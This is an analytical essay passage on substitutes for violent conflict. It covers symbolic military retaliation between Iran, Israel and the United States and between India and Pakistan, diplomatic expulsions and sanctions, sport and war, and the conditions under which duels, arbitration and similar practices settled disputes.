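On 1 April 2024 an Israeli air strike on Iran's consular compound in Damascus killed General Mohammad Reza Zahedi and several other officers. On the night of 13 April Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles at Israel, its first direct attack on the country from Iranian soil. Iran's foreign minister said he had given neighbouring countries 72 hours' notice, which American officials denied. The drones were slow, so Israel had hours of warning either way. Israel and its partners shot down nearly everything. The attack lightly damaged an air base, and falling debris badly injured a seven-year-old girl. While the attack was still under way, Iran's mission to the United Nations wrote that "the matter can be deemed concluded".

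*Chicken Versus Bumper Cars in Conflict Escalation* (Tallis, 2025) suggests that Iran may have designed the attack to fail. In a game of chicken, both players know they could be badly hurt, and the one more willing to risk it wins, whereas in bumper cars neither expects serious damage. Tallis thinks good air defences let Iran play bumper cars, because it could put on a show of force and rely on the defenders to prevent a disaster.

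The Washington Institute sees no reason to think Iran's attack was symbolic. A few dozen drones would have been enough for a spectacle, whereas a salvo of 300 looks like an attempt to get some weapons through. That seems the better reading, though the evidence does not rule out mixed motives. Iran could have wanted to hit the air base and still have been relieved that the damage was slight.

President Biden urged Israel to treat its successful defence as a victory. On 19 April, Israel replied with a small strike that damaged an air-defence radar near Isfahan, close to important nuclear sites. Israel did not officially claim the strike, and Iranian officials spoke of a few small drones. Iranian commanders could see what Israel could reach, but because Israel had not boasted publicly, their government could more easily ignore the attack, and it did not respond.

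The quiet lasted less than six months. On 1 October, after Israel had killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah, Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles with little warning. Tallis counts two deaths and tens of millions of dollars in damage, and classes the attack as a game of chicken. Later that month Israel replied with a limited strike that knocked out the radars of four air-defence sites around Tehran and another near Abadan, which made a much larger attack easier. Iran again held back, partly because Israeli aircraft could now operate over the country almost unopposed.

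### Al Udeid and after

Israel launched that larger attack on 13 June 2025. The war lasted twelve days and killed about a thousand people in Iran and more than two dozen civilians in Israel. On 21 June seven American bombers dropped fourteen heavy bombs on Iranian nuclear sites.

Two days later Iran fired fourteen missiles at Al Udeid, an American-run air base in Qatar. The number matched the number of American bombs, which made it clear that Iran was claiming to have retaliated equally. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025) says that Iran gave notice through Qatar, which closed its airspace. The Americans had already moved their aircraft away. Trump told a rally that Iran had asked to take "14 shots" and that he had told them to go ahead (TRT World, 2025). However, *Trump Said He OK'd Iran's Plan to Strike Al Udeid* (2025)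 reported that his top military adviser described troops at the base fighting off a real attack. Both accounts can be true, because troops who have been warned of a missile attack still have to defend against it.

Trump thanked Iran for the notice and called its response "very weak". He said the defenders had stopped thirteen missiles and let the last one go because it posed no threat. But one missile hit a dome that protected a $15 million communications terminal. The Pentagon admitted this only on 11 July, after satellite images had shown the dome missing (Gambrell, 2025, *Pentagon acknowledges Iran's attack on Qatar air base hit dome*). Iran's Supreme National Security Council said its missiles had "smashed" the base. The two governments gave their own people contradictory accounts, and neither government needed the accounts to match.

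A ceasefire followed within hours. The strike probably made it easier for Iran to accept one, but other things had changed too. The United States had hit its intended sites, and Israel had done much of what it set out to do.

The ceasefire held for eight months. In January 2026 Iran's foreign minister warned that his country would be "firing back with everything we have" if attacked again (Newser's *In WSJ Op-Ed, Iran's Top Diplomat Has Words for Trump* (2026)). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This time Iran fired at Israel, at American bases and at Gulf states, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The war has killed thousands of people.

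Smaller exchanges continued after a ceasefire in April and an interim peace agreement on 17 June. Later that month a projectile hit a cargo ship in the strait, the United States struck Iranian targets, and Iran fired at American installations in Kuwait and Bahrain. At least one person died before both sides agreed to stop, according to The Indian Express' *US and Iran 'stand down' on strikes* (2026). The truce collapsed in July.

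The New Arab's *US strikes Iranian targets in the Strait of Hormuz* reported that American forces struck Iranian islands in the Strait of Hormuz in early November without announcing it. That month Iran also attacked bases in Bahrain and Kuwait, whose governments said they had intercepted the weapons. These strikes were less intense than the fighting in March, but they limited a war that had already begun. On 4 December the American blockade of Iran was still in force, and Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* adds that a British naval monitor had recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in November.

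Symbolic retaliation ended several rounds of this conflict and delayed a larger war, but did not prevent it. The delay was valuable, since nearly five and a half years passed after Al Asad before the United States openly bombed Iran. But none of the exchanges settled the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, and by 2025 Israel had badly weakened both Hezbollah and Iran's air defences. Powell's account of shifting power explains the timing of the larger war better than any single misread signal. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) suggests that Iran kept its stronger options in reserve and used its restrained attacks to study Israeli and American missile defences.

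### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, went through a similar sequence. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, and a militant group based in Pakistan claimed responsibility. Indian jets then bombed what India called a training camp near Balakot, inside Pakistan. India gave no warning but described the strike as "non-military" because it had avoided Pakistan's armed forces. Indian officials claimed to have killed about 300 militants. Pakistan said the bombs had landed among trees, and satellite images showed the main buildings still standing. Indian voters could still believe in a victory, and Pakistan had few losses to avenge.

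The next day Pakistan dropped bombs on open ground near Indian military positions and said it had missed on purpose. In the air battle that followed, Pakistani forces shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot. Pakistan returned him two days later, and the air strikes stopped. As in Tehran, nervous air defenders caused some of the worst losses. An Indian crew shot down one of India's own helicopters, killing six airmen and a civilian on the ground.

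In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. On 7 May India fired missiles at nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir. It called its action "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and again said it had spared military targets. But Pakistan reported 31 civilian deaths and claimed to have shot down five Indian jets. Within three days the two countries were attacking each other's air bases. They agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May, after American officials called both governments. By the two countries' own counts, more than 70 people had died.

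India described its 2025 strikes in careful terms, but they killed too many people to be symbolic. Public expectations had also grown. In 2016 India announced that its soldiers had raided militant camps just across the line dividing Kashmir, and Pakistan avoided having to respond by denying that the raid had happened. After that raid and the air strike of 2019, another small action would probably have looked weak to Indian voters. Even a limited response can become the minimum the public will accept next time.

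### Expelling diplomats

Governments can retaliate without weapons. In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russia and expelled 23 Russian diplomats. Russia denied involvement and expelled 23 British diplomats.

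The United States then expelled 60 Russians and closed Russia's consulate in Seattle. Russia expelled 60 Americans and closed the US consulate in St Petersburg. Russia also expelled thirteen Ukrainian diplomats after Ukraine expelled thirteen Russians, and four diplomats each from France, Germany, Poland and Canada, which had each expelled four Russians. Altogether, more than two dozen countries expelled about 150 Russians.

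Expelling equal numbers gives both sides an obvious place to stop, as equal numbers of deaths did for feuding families, but the two sides can still disagree about what should be equal. Russia also told Britain to withdraw more than 50 further staff, so that the two countries' missions would be the same size. A government can also delay its response. When President Obama expelled 35 Russians in December 2016, President Putin declined to respond, apparently hoping for better relations with Trump. Seven months later, after Congress had voted for new sanctions, Putin ordered the American missions in Russia to cut their staff by 755.

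The 2018 expulsions impressed Britain's allies and public more clearly than they deterred Russia. Britain could use them to show that many governments believed its account, which it could not have shown with its own 23 expulsions alone. They did Russia less practical harm than one might expect from their number, because the United States said that Russia could apply to send replacements. Larger expulsions can do real damage. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled more than 600 Russian officials, and the head of Britain's security service, MI5, judged that over 400 of them were spies.

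### Sanctions for an audience

Some economic sanctions do their targets almost no harm. In March 2014, after Russia had moved to annex Crimea, the United States froze the American assets of several Russian officials and banned them from visiting. One of them, Vladislav Surkov, said that all he cared about in America was Tupac Shakur, Allen Ginsberg and Jackson Pollock, and that he did not need a visa for their work. Russia banned nine Americans in return, including Senator John McCain, who joked that he would have to cancel his spring break in Siberia.

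In a 1967 study of sanctions against Rhodesia, the sociologist Johan Galtung explained that sanctions appeal to governments that cannot use force but would look complicit if they did nothing, because sanctions at least express disapproval. James Lindsay reviewed trade sanctions in 1986 and found that they usually failed to change the target's policy or deter it, but worked better as symbols for audiences at home and abroad. In 2011 Taehee Whang found that American presidents tended to gain public approval after imposing sanctions, which suggests that voters reward a leader for being seen to act.

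These findings do not show that leaders impose sanctions mainly to win approval, since a president may hope to change a foreign government's behaviour and also welcome the approval. Officials also have a reason to describe a sanction as a message once it has failed to achieve anything else. Broad trade sanctions can still harm ordinary people by leaving them without work or medicine.

### When restraint looks like weakness

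An opponent may not know whether a state is holding back or cannot do more. Suppose it initially thinks the two equally likely, and expects to intercept nearly all the missiles in a salvo 90 per cent of the time if the attacker is weak and 60 per cent if it is holding back. One such result raises the probability of weakness to 60 per cent, and three in a row raise it to 77 per cent. Tallis similarly argues that repeated strikes may persuade a defender that the attacker plays bumper cars because it would lose at chicken. Chatham House reports that some observers did take Iran's restraint in June 2025 for weakness. That may have made the attack of February 2026 look less dangerous than it was, although the American and Israeli governments had many other reasons for it.

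Good defences can also create moral hazard by encouraging attacks. If a country stops nearly every missile, severe retaliation looks disproportionate, so its enemy can attack to impress people at home at little risk. The defender still has to pay to stop the missiles. A former financial adviser to Israel's military chief estimated that defending the country on the night of 13 April 2024 cost more than $1 billion.

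Tallis considers two ways to discourage such attacks. A government could announce that it will punish any strike, even a harmless one, but if one came, it would have to escalate or break its word. It could instead leave its response uncertain, but an attacker might still guess that a harmless strike would go unpunished. Either policy could also discourage an enemy from choosing a harmless response over a deadly one.

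The attacker cannot fully control how much harm a strike does. If the defenders stop 99 per cent of 300 drones and missiles, three get through, but if they stop only 95 per cent, fifteen do, and one may hit an apartment building. The defending government would then have to decide whether to treat the attack as an act of war, probably within hours and without knowing what the attacker intended.

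## Sport as a substitute for fighting

Governments have also retaliated by boycotting sporting events. The United States boycotted the 1980 Moscow Olympics over the invasion of Afghanistan, and the Soviet Union stayed away from Los Angeles four years later, according to CSIS's *The 2026 World Cup*. More often, people have hoped that sport would make fighting less likely by draining aggression, teaching restraint or settling a dispute through a match. Only a match that settles a dispute replaces a particular fight, while the other two would make people less inclined to fight at all.

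### Draining aggression

In psychology, *catharsis* is the idea that aggression builds up and needs an outlet. Heelas (1983) treats it as the hypothesis that humans are genetically programmed to need this release. If this is right, societies with more rough sport should fight fewer wars. The rival view is that people who admire fighting also admire it in their games, so war and rough sport should occur together.

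In 1973 the anthropologist Richard Sipes tested the two views by comparing ten warlike societies with ten peaceful ones. He counted a sport as combative if, for example, opponents hit each other, fought over ground or acted out a battle. Nine of the warlike societies had such sports, compared with two of the peaceful ones. He also found no sign, over several decades of American history, that combative sports lost popularity when the country was at war.

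Twenty societies is a small sample. If war and sport were unrelated, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance in about one in 180 samples. But if Sipes had misjudged one society in each group, so that the counts were eight and three, a split at least that uneven would occur in one in 14. Neighbouring peoples copy each other's games, so the twenty cases may not be fully independent.

Sipes tentatively concluded that sports foster aggression, according to antropologi.info's *Is the Football World Cup a peacemaker?*. His comparison is better evidence against catharsis than for that conclusion, because war could instead have encouraged the sports. *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (2004), a review of cross-cultural research, also links war to warlike sports. Its evidence fits the theory that war comes first and leads parents to raise their sons to be aggressive, with murder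 and assault as unintended results. Team games may be part of that training. University of Oregon's *Early societies used games to prepare them for war, study finds* describes research on foragers whose games let players practise coordination, timing and the division of labour in relative safety.

Studies of individuals have not found the draining effect either. Jeffrey Goldstein and Robert Arms questioned spectators before and after a 1969 American football game between the army and navy academies. Hostility rose among supporters of both teams, but not among spectators at a gymnastics meet. In an experiment Brad Bushman published in 2002, students received insulting comments on an essay. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, and others sat quietly. When the students could then blast that person with noise, those who had sat quietly were less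 aggressive.

### Rules and self-control

The sociologists Norbert Elias and Eric Dunning argued in *Quest for Excitement* (1986) that people go to a match more to feel tension than to get rid of it. In their view, modern life requires people to control their feelings closely, and sport lets them enjoy a struggle whose rules prevent most serious harm.

The rules of sport became stricter over several centuries. In the ancient Greek *pankration*, a fighter could strangle his opponent, and judges once crowned a fighter who had died just as his opponent gave up. English villages played football with no fixed team sizes and few limits on violence. Some clubs left the Football Association when it was founded in 1863 because it banned kicking opponents' shins, but the rugby union banned this too in 1871. Elias linked the earlier part of this change to politics, noting that English landowners in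 the eighteenth century took up sports with stricter rules while they were learning to hand over power peacefully to their opponents in Parliament.

The games in this history became gentler, but that doesn't show that they made people gentler. Elias attributed much of the change to the state, which had taken control of the use of force. Players who attack each other after a match in London can be arrested, but no police force has authority over two countries whose teams have played each other. Even within a country, restraint on the pitch did not always spread to the crowd. Dunning spent years studying English football hooligans, who fought around matches played under strict rules.

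George Orwell had made the opposite case in December 1945, after the Moscow team Dynamo toured Britain. He called serious sport "war minus the shooting". He relied on hearsay that players came to blows at one match and that another was a free-for-all, but the spectators worried him more. Orwell thought sport made rivalry between nations worse, because a country that sends out eleven men as its champions feels humiliated when they lose. He did not think it was a main cause of the rivalry. Later researchers tested whether international football makes countries more aggressive.

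### Countries that barely qualified

The political scientist Andrew Bertoli compared countries that narrowly qualified for the World Cup between 1958 and 2010 with countries that narrowly missed out. If one team qualified with 15 points and another missed out with 14, luck probably made the difference. Comparing all the countries that played with all those that didn't would be misleading, because they differ in wealth, size and much else.

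Bertoli found 142 cases in which a country finished within two points of the cut-off for World Cup qualification. The countries that barely qualified and those that barely missed out had been similarly aggressive beforehand, judging by how many *militarized interstate disputes* they had started. In these incidents, a state explicitly threatens, displays or uses military force against another. In the World Cup year, the countries that had barely qualified started many more disputes than the others. The difference was greatest where football was the most popular sport and in non-democracies. Bertoli found a similar rise in 78 cases from regional championships, including the Africa Cup of Nations.

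Countries that met at the World Cup also had more disputes with each other afterwards. Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017) reports that the number of these pairs with at least one dispute rose from 9 to 14, an increase of 56 per cent but only five pairs, and their total number of disputes rose from 9 to 21. Dartmouth's *World Cup Contenders Beware* (2018) reports a later estimate by Bertoli and George Yin that meeting in the group stage made a fall in trade between two countries 12 per cent more likely.

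Bertoli's main comparison is much stronger evidence than a list of anecdotes, and the similar result from regional tournaments makes a fluke less likely. But military disputes are rare, so 142 cases is a small sample. Published studies that rely on cases near a cut-off can also exaggerate an effect, because journals prefer striking results.

### Victories and violence at home

Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante (2019) found in *Building Nations Through Shared Experiences* that football can make a country more peaceful internally. They first used surveys that asked more than 37,000 people in 25 African countries whether they felt more attached to their nation or to their ethnic group. Some people happened to be interviewed in the fifteen days before an important match, and others in the fifteen days after it.

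After a victory, people were 37 per cent less likely to put their ethnic group first and 30 per cent more likely to trust people from other groups. The effect was larger after victories over traditional rivals and absent after friendly matches. People did not become more confident about the economy or more favourable to the president, so the results probably reflect more than a good mood.

Their second test compared 49 cases in which a country barely qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations with 60 in which it barely failed to. In one group for the 2012 tournament, for example, Mali, Cape Verde and Zimbabwe could all still qualify on the last day, and Mali went through on a one-goal difference. The test covered violent events such as battles, killings and riots for about six months before and after. Countries that qualified had about 9 per cent fewer violent events afterwards than those that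 didn't.

Léonie Delpeyrou and Simone Bertoli challenged this second result in a 2024 replication, *Building Nations through Shared Experiences*. They found 41 errors in the choice of the 109 cases. After they corrected these, the evidence was much weaker, and several versions of the analysis showed no significant effect. A check on violence before qualification also raised doubts about whether the two groups were comparable.

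Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante (2024), in *Building Nations through Shared Experiences*, replied that most of the supposed errors were different choices about which cases to include, and that their own choices were better. They accepted some mistakes, and in November 2024 their *Correction to “Building Nations through Shared Experiences”* removed six cases and added six others.

| Result | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
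|---|---|---|
| People who put their ethnic group first, after a victory | 37% fewer | 29% fewer |
| People who trust other ethnic groups, after a victory | 30% more | 30% more |
| Violent events, after barely qualifying | 9% fewer | 8% fewer |

The margin of error matters more than the small change in the last row, because the corrected figures are compatible with anything from almost no reduction in violence to a reduction of about 14 per cent. When the analysis uses a simple count of events instead of a logarithm, the reduction is no longer statistically significant. The evidence for an effect on identity is stronger, although the correction also made victories look less different from draws and defeats. Simone Bertoli was still presenting the critique in September 2025, according to the French research centre CERDI (2025).

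Both football findings can be true, because they concern different opponents. A victory may lead people from rival ethnic groups to see themselves as one nation, which gives them less reason to fight each other. But a stronger national identity can make foreigners look more like opponents, and a leader may find it easier to threaten another country when the public feels united and proud. Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues regard the rise in disputes between states as consistent with their results.

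They found only weak signs in their own data of hostility to foreigners after a victory. People were about 10 per cent more likely to dislike having immigrants or foreign workers as neighbours, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. IE University's *Politics on the Podium* also mentions a study of African football in which winning strengthened ties between people of the same country and worsened their attitudes to refugees. *Sports nationalism and xenophobia* (Pinto, 2024) reports evidence from Germany that international matches can increase hostility to immigrants.

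The two effects can't be netted against each other to show whether football causes more violence than it prevents, because one study counts disputes between states, which range from threats to wars, and the other counts violent events within countries, which may be riots or battles. The matches did not replace fights in either study, since the teams were not playing for anything that their governments or ethnic groups disputed.

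### Playing for a prize

Native peoples of the American Southeast, including the Choctaw, Creek and Cherokee, sometimes played for something valuable. In their game, *stickball*, each player carried two sticks with small cups or nets at the end and used them to catch the ball and throw it towards the other side's goal. Some called the game the little brother of war. Players prepared with fasting, dances and ritual scratching, much as warriors did, and broken bones were common.

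The American painter George Catlin watched the Choctaw play stickball in the 1830s, with hundreds of men on the field and thousands watching. Families bet blankets, kettles, guns and horses. They gave everything to stakeholders, who guarded it through the night before the match, so the losers could not refuse to hand it over afterwards.

Elderly Creeks in Oklahoma told the linguist Mary Haas in the late 1930s that their towns had belonged to two rival divisions and played matches only against towns in the other division. A town that kept losing to the same opponent eventually had to leave its own division and join the winner's. This is good evidence that losing towns accepted a serious penalty, though it rests on people's memories of an older custom. They also had good reasons to accept it, since the towns belonged to the same confederacy and the one that changed divisions gained the winner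 as a friend.

Disputes over land were harder to settle with a game. Around 1790, the Creek and the Choctaw are supposed to have agreed to settle a territorial dispute with a match. In one version they played for the land between the Tombigbee and Black Warrior rivers, in what is now Alabama, and in another for a beaver pond near the Noxubee River in Mississippi. The Creek won, or claimed to have won, and a fight between the players grew into a battle that reportedly killed hundreds of people.

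The familiar versions of this story come from settlers and local historians who wrote down other people's memories in the nineteenth century, long after the match. The versions disagree about the prize, and a death toll can easily grow in the retelling. The story is therefore weak evidence of what happened in 1790, though it is reasonable evidence that people in the region thought a match could decide who owned land.

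If the match did end like this, one reason is that no third party could hold a river valley as a stake until the game was over. Many of the players were also warriors, and they were already angry and carrying sticks. At Thyrea, the Greek armies had gone home before their champions fought, although the result was still disputed. A stickball match instead brought both sides' warriors together for a day of rough physical contact in front of their families.

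### The Football War

In June 1969 El Salvador and Honduras met in the qualifying rounds for the 1970 World Cup. Each won at home, amid violence against visiting supporters, and El Salvador won the deciding match in Mexico City on 27 June. The Salvadoran army invaded Honduras on 14 July. The fighting lasted about four days and killed perhaps 2,000 people or more, most of them Honduran civilians.

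Even JNS's *The World Cup in the shadow of war*, an article about football igniting war, notes that El Salvador and Honduras were already on bad terms before the matches. Large estates held much of the farmland in crowded El Salvador, and some 300,000 Salvadorans had moved to Honduras to find land or work. Honduras was under pressure from its own poor farmers, and in 1969 it used a land reform law to evict Salvadoran settlers. Tens of thousands fled back to El Salvador with stories of abuse.

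The matches probably angered both publics and made compromise harder. They could not have settled the quarrel, because they decided only which team reached the next qualifying round. El Salvador invaded after winning, so it was not rejecting a defeat. The governments signed a peace treaty in 1980 and later sent the rest of their border dispute to the International Court of Justice, which ruled on it in 1992.

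## What made the substitutes hold or fail

The ten practices differ most in whether they settled anything. The table gives the usual pattern for each, and nearly every row has exceptions.

| Practice | What it replaced | Did the result settle the dispute? | Why the loser accepted it | Who bore the cost | How it usually failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal contests | Fights to serious injury | Usually | It expected to lose a real fight | Both contestants | Even matches, or a loser with no future to protect |
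| Restrained battles | Deadlier fighting, in some cases | Rarely | Terrain or allies protected both sides, so there was little to accept | Warriors, then whole villages | Allies stayed away or changed sides |
| Payment for killings | Revenge killings | Often | Payment, pressure from neighbours, threat of outlawry | The killer and his relatives | Relatives refused payment, or elders lost control |
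| Combat of champions | Battle between armies | Seldom | An oath, or the death of its ruler | The champions, then often the armies | The losing army could still fight |
| Trial by battle or ordeal | Judgment on evidence | Yes | The court enforced it | Champions, litigants and the accused | Juries offered a better method, or priests withdrew |
| Duel of honour | Brawls and vendettas at first, later often nothing | Usually, between the two men | Both had shown courage | Duellists and their families | The code created new quarrels |
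| Arbitration | War or a long quarrel | Usually, if both sides chose it | Reputation, other interests, political cover | The losing state | The loser kept land it already held |
| Limited and proxy wars | War between great powers | Seldom | Fear of a wider war | People living where the war took place | A side facing defeat crossed a limit |
| Symbolic retaliation | A damaging counter-attack | It ended one exchange | It had few losses to avenge | Bystanders, in the worst accidents | Restraint looked weak, or a strike killed too many |
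| Sport | Usually nothing | Only when the sides played for a stake | Someone else held the stake | Players and losing bettors | Defeat angered players or spectators |

Animal contests, payments, trials and arbitration regularly decided who got what. In these, the loser usually knew that fighting on was hopeless or faced people who could punish him for it. Fights between champions, restrained battles and limited wars mostly left the dispute unsettled.

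The last column shows how each practice failed but not how often. Chroniclers remembered Thyrea because it went wrong, and few people recorded quarrels that were settled by handing over pigs, so the historical record overstates failure. Counts of compliance with court rulings make compliance look more common than it is, because governments choose which disputes to send to court.

### Weapons, fighters, methods and consequences

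A substitute can change the weapons, who fights, how the conflict is decided or what happens to the loser. Many practices changed more than one of these, and each change brings its own difficulty.

Limits on weapons leave the same people facing each other over the same grievance, so they have to keep to the limit while angry or losing. In eighteenth-century Irish duels, about 39 per cent of men who fought with swords died, compared with 6 per cent of those who used pistols, according to figures Ahn and colleagues take from the historian James Kelly. But a milder weapon is partly a sign that people already want milder fights. Shoemaker found that five of eighteen London swordsmen died in the early eighteenth century and four of twenty-two later, when more stopped at first blood. Those numbers are too small to prove a decline, but they fit his view that manners changed before the weapons did.

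Changing who fights changes the odds, so an army that would probably win a war may refuse a combat of champions, even though it would spare both armies. Hired champions create the same problem for a poor litigant, whose richer opponent may be able to hire a better fighter. In a proxy war, where the substitutes are another country's people, the sponsors may accept the odds because others suffer the harm.

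A new method of deciding a conflict can be entirely independent of fighting strength, as when a judge rules on the basis of a colonial treaty. This gives the weaker side a chance it would not have in a war, but if the stronger side loses, it is still fully able to fight. Such methods therefore depend most on enforcement.

Changing only the consequence of losing can leave each side's odds of winning the same. Suppose one army would win a war seven times in ten, for a prize worth 100, and the two sides agree not to chase a beaten enemy or burn its villages, which cuts the damage from 20 to 5 for each. With the odds unchanged, the expected value of war rises from 50 to 65 for the stronger side and from 10 to 25 for the weaker one, so neither has a reason to object.

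The difficulty is that a side that used to give way may fight once fighting does less damage. With 100 at stake, a weak side with a 15 per cent chance of winning would lose 5 on average by fighting when the damage is 20, so it concedes. When the damage is only 5, it gains 10 on average, so it fights. The stronger side used to get the whole 100 without a battle and now averages 80. A safe Pareto improvement has to prevent this reaction, and most historical practices had no means of doing so. Payment for killings also changed the consequence, and it could worsen a war as well as end one. *Unjamap*, an entry in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's database, describes fighting between two tribes in Papua New Guinea that a complicated system of retribution and compensation made worse.

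### What a lasting substitute needs

Both sides need to be able to tell who has won. In English trial by battle, a fighter lost if he cried "craven", and the defendant won if he was still fighting when the stars came out, but at Thyrea, Sparta and Argos each had a reasonable claim to victory. The loser may still want to fight on after a clear result, but everyone else can see who is breaking the agreement. Duellists in the American South took care to make the outcome clear. In September 1834 a South Carolina newspaper printed a notice, signed by three men, announcing that the affair between William Allston and William Armstrong had been "Honorably adjusted". The notice gave no details of the quarrel, but after it appeared either man would have found it hard to claim that the matter was still open.

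Each side's odds in the substitute also have to be close enough to its odds in the real fight. Roaring works for stags because the stag that roars better would probably also win a fight with antlers. Antony's challenge to Octavian fell far short of this condition, because Octavian had almost won the war and had nothing to gain from an even fight. The odds can differ more when the real fight would do more harm.

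A contest that matches the odds of war too closely may reveal that no deal is possible. Powell points out that Britain grew more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Assessment prevents fights when the weaker party learns that it should yield, but not when a party learns that yielding now will only bring larger demands.

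Substitutes also need a penalty for escalating or for refusing the result. An Icelander who would not pay compensation risked outlawry, whereas Ethiopia kept Badme for eighteen years without punishment. Without a penalty, the two sides may never reach an agreement at all. Baliga and Sjöström note that even a state that wants only security may attack if it has no assurance of lasting peace, because it fears its opponent will strike first or grow too strong.

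Keeping penalties ready costs money even when nobody breaks the rules. Powell shows that a state may prefer war to peace if it must pay indefinitely for the forces that deter an attack. Forces that cost 3 units a year cost 60 over twenty years, so a war expected to cost 40 may look cheaper if it would remove the threat for good. Every restraint that rests on retaliation has this weakness, including the limits in Korea. A village court with a few magistrates is much cheaper to maintain.

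A substitute for fighting holds only if the two sides' future dealings are worth protecting. Britain paid damages over the *Alabama*, a Confederate warship built in England, partly because it would need neutral countries to refuse warships to its own enemies in later wars. A young honeybee queen has no such reason to settle with a rival, because a queen that loses has no future to protect.

But a valuable future can also push people into a fight. Ahn and colleagues identified 56 American senators who took part in at least one affair of honour, roughly a fifth of all senators from states that tolerated duelling. *Harper's Weekly* wrote in 1859 that in many states a politician who would not fight could not win votes. These men accepted challenges because they had a great deal to lose. In Johnstone's model, too, animals fight more because others are watching. The prospect of future dealings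 helps a settlement hold only where neighbours, voters or allies think better of someone who accepts it.

The last condition is stable technology. London duellists refused rifled barrels and sights by convention, even as gunsmiths improved everything else. The Enga had a similar rule against guns, and when it failed in 1990, their elders lost control of the fighting. In the war between the Unjamap and their enemies, about 6,000 fighters had some 550 to 600 military weapons, in an area where people had rarely seen a gun before 1990. A rule that depends on who holds power in a clan is unlikely to survive such a rapid change.

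For a result to last, the balance of strength between the two sides may have to stay the same, as well as the weapons. A result that matched that balance can fail when the balance shifts, as it did between Venezuela and Guyana and between Israel and Iran.

### When one condition can replace another

Few practices met all five conditions, and some lasted for centuries without one or two of them. A strong court can make up for most missing conditions. When a sheriff enforced the verdict, it hardly mattered that the champions' strength was unrelated to the landholders' own. Where there is no sheriff, reputation can partly replace enforcement, as it did when Britain paid the United States.

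Courts can also replace a substitute that relied on reputation, such as duelling. Jensen and Ramey (2020), cited by Ahn and colleagues, used the density of post offices to measure how well the American state functioned in different places, and found that duels were rarer where there were more post offices. This may have other causes, since places with many post offices probably also had more towns and banks. The end of Southern duelling doesn't isolate the effect of courts either. At least five duels involving senators took place in every decade from 1800 to 1860, and then they almost stopped, but the Civil War killed about one in eight white men and boys in the Confederacy and changed far more than the courts.

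A penalty for refusing can lead people to accept a contest even without good odds. In Ahn and colleagues' model, two men compete for public esteem, and a duel can improve only one man's chance of winning. At most one of them therefore wants to fight. The other accepts to avoid disgrace, so dueling can survive even though half the participants would rather be without it.

Good information can replace a penalty, as it does for stags, but only while the substitute contest predicts who would win a real fight. An arbitrator's ruling against the stronger state holds only if reputation or outside pressure supports it, or if that state can do without the prize.

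I can find no good replacement for a recognisable result. Courts, neighbours and allies need to know whom to punish, and they may still sympathise with a loser who can honestly dispute the outcome. Other conditions can usually stand in for one another, but technology is a partial exception. Institutions may adapt to a new weapon, but among the Enga this took about fifteen years and thousands of deaths.

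### Safer fights and more of them

A substitute can meet every condition and still do more harm than the fights it replaced if people use it much more often. Suppose a town has ten brawls a year, and each kills 0.2 people on average, for a total of 2 deaths. If duels replace the brawls, each kills only 0.06 people on average, but because duels are respectable and fairly safe, the town has forty a year, for a total of 2.4 deaths.

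| Fights in a year | Deaths per fight | Deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 brawls | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 33 duels | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 40 duels | 0.06 | 2.4 |
| 40 duels and 4 remaining brawls | 0.06 and 0.20 | 3.2 |

The duel is less than a third as deadly as the brawl, so it saves lives only if the number of fights stays below about three and a third times what it was. The last row allows for brawlers who ignore the new custom. Each brawl that continues reduces the number of duels the town can have before deaths exceed the old total.

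London's real figures come close to this pattern. Shoemaker's death rates are per man, so a duel between two men killed a little over 0.4 people on average with swords and about 0.14 with pistols. The number of duels would have had to triple to offset the fall in deaths per duel. On Corfield's figures, recorded duels more than tripled in the late eighteenth century, but the later records are so much fuller that nobody can tell whether yearly deaths rose.

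France had many more duels and far fewer deaths per duel. Historia gives one historian's estimate of up to 500 duels a year until 1914, well above Nye's minimum of 200. It also quotes a Berlin newspaper that mocked French duels in 1901 as presenting "not the slightest danger". Even so, 500 duels would cause fewer deaths than the ten brawls in the example only if they killed fewer than one person per 250 duels.

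Making a fight deadlier can also reduce total deaths. In Ahn and colleagues' simulation, deaths per public quarrel rise at first as duels become more dangerous, because some men die in them, but then fall because fewer men issue challenges. The results depend on assumptions about how much men value their lives and reputations, so they can't be used to determine how dangerous a real duel should have been.

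Defenders of duelling said that more people would die without it. In 1878 Barnwell Rhett complained that street fights in the South had fifty times the mortality of duels. As a death rate this is impossible, since about 7 per cent of the senators who came under fire in duels died, and fifty times that is 350 per cent. He may have meant the total number of deaths, but after the Civil War the South had many reasons for violence besides the lack of duels.

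The Enga wars show that deaths per fight can be a very misleading measure of success. The 501 wars from 1991 to 2010 killed an average of 9.6 people each. Because the averages were much higher in the first decade, at least about three in five of the wars must have taken place in the second. Total deaths may have halved between the two decades or even risen, depending on how the wars were spread within the second. The small number of wars that the University of Utah reports for 2010 and 2011 is much better evidence of success than the lower average.

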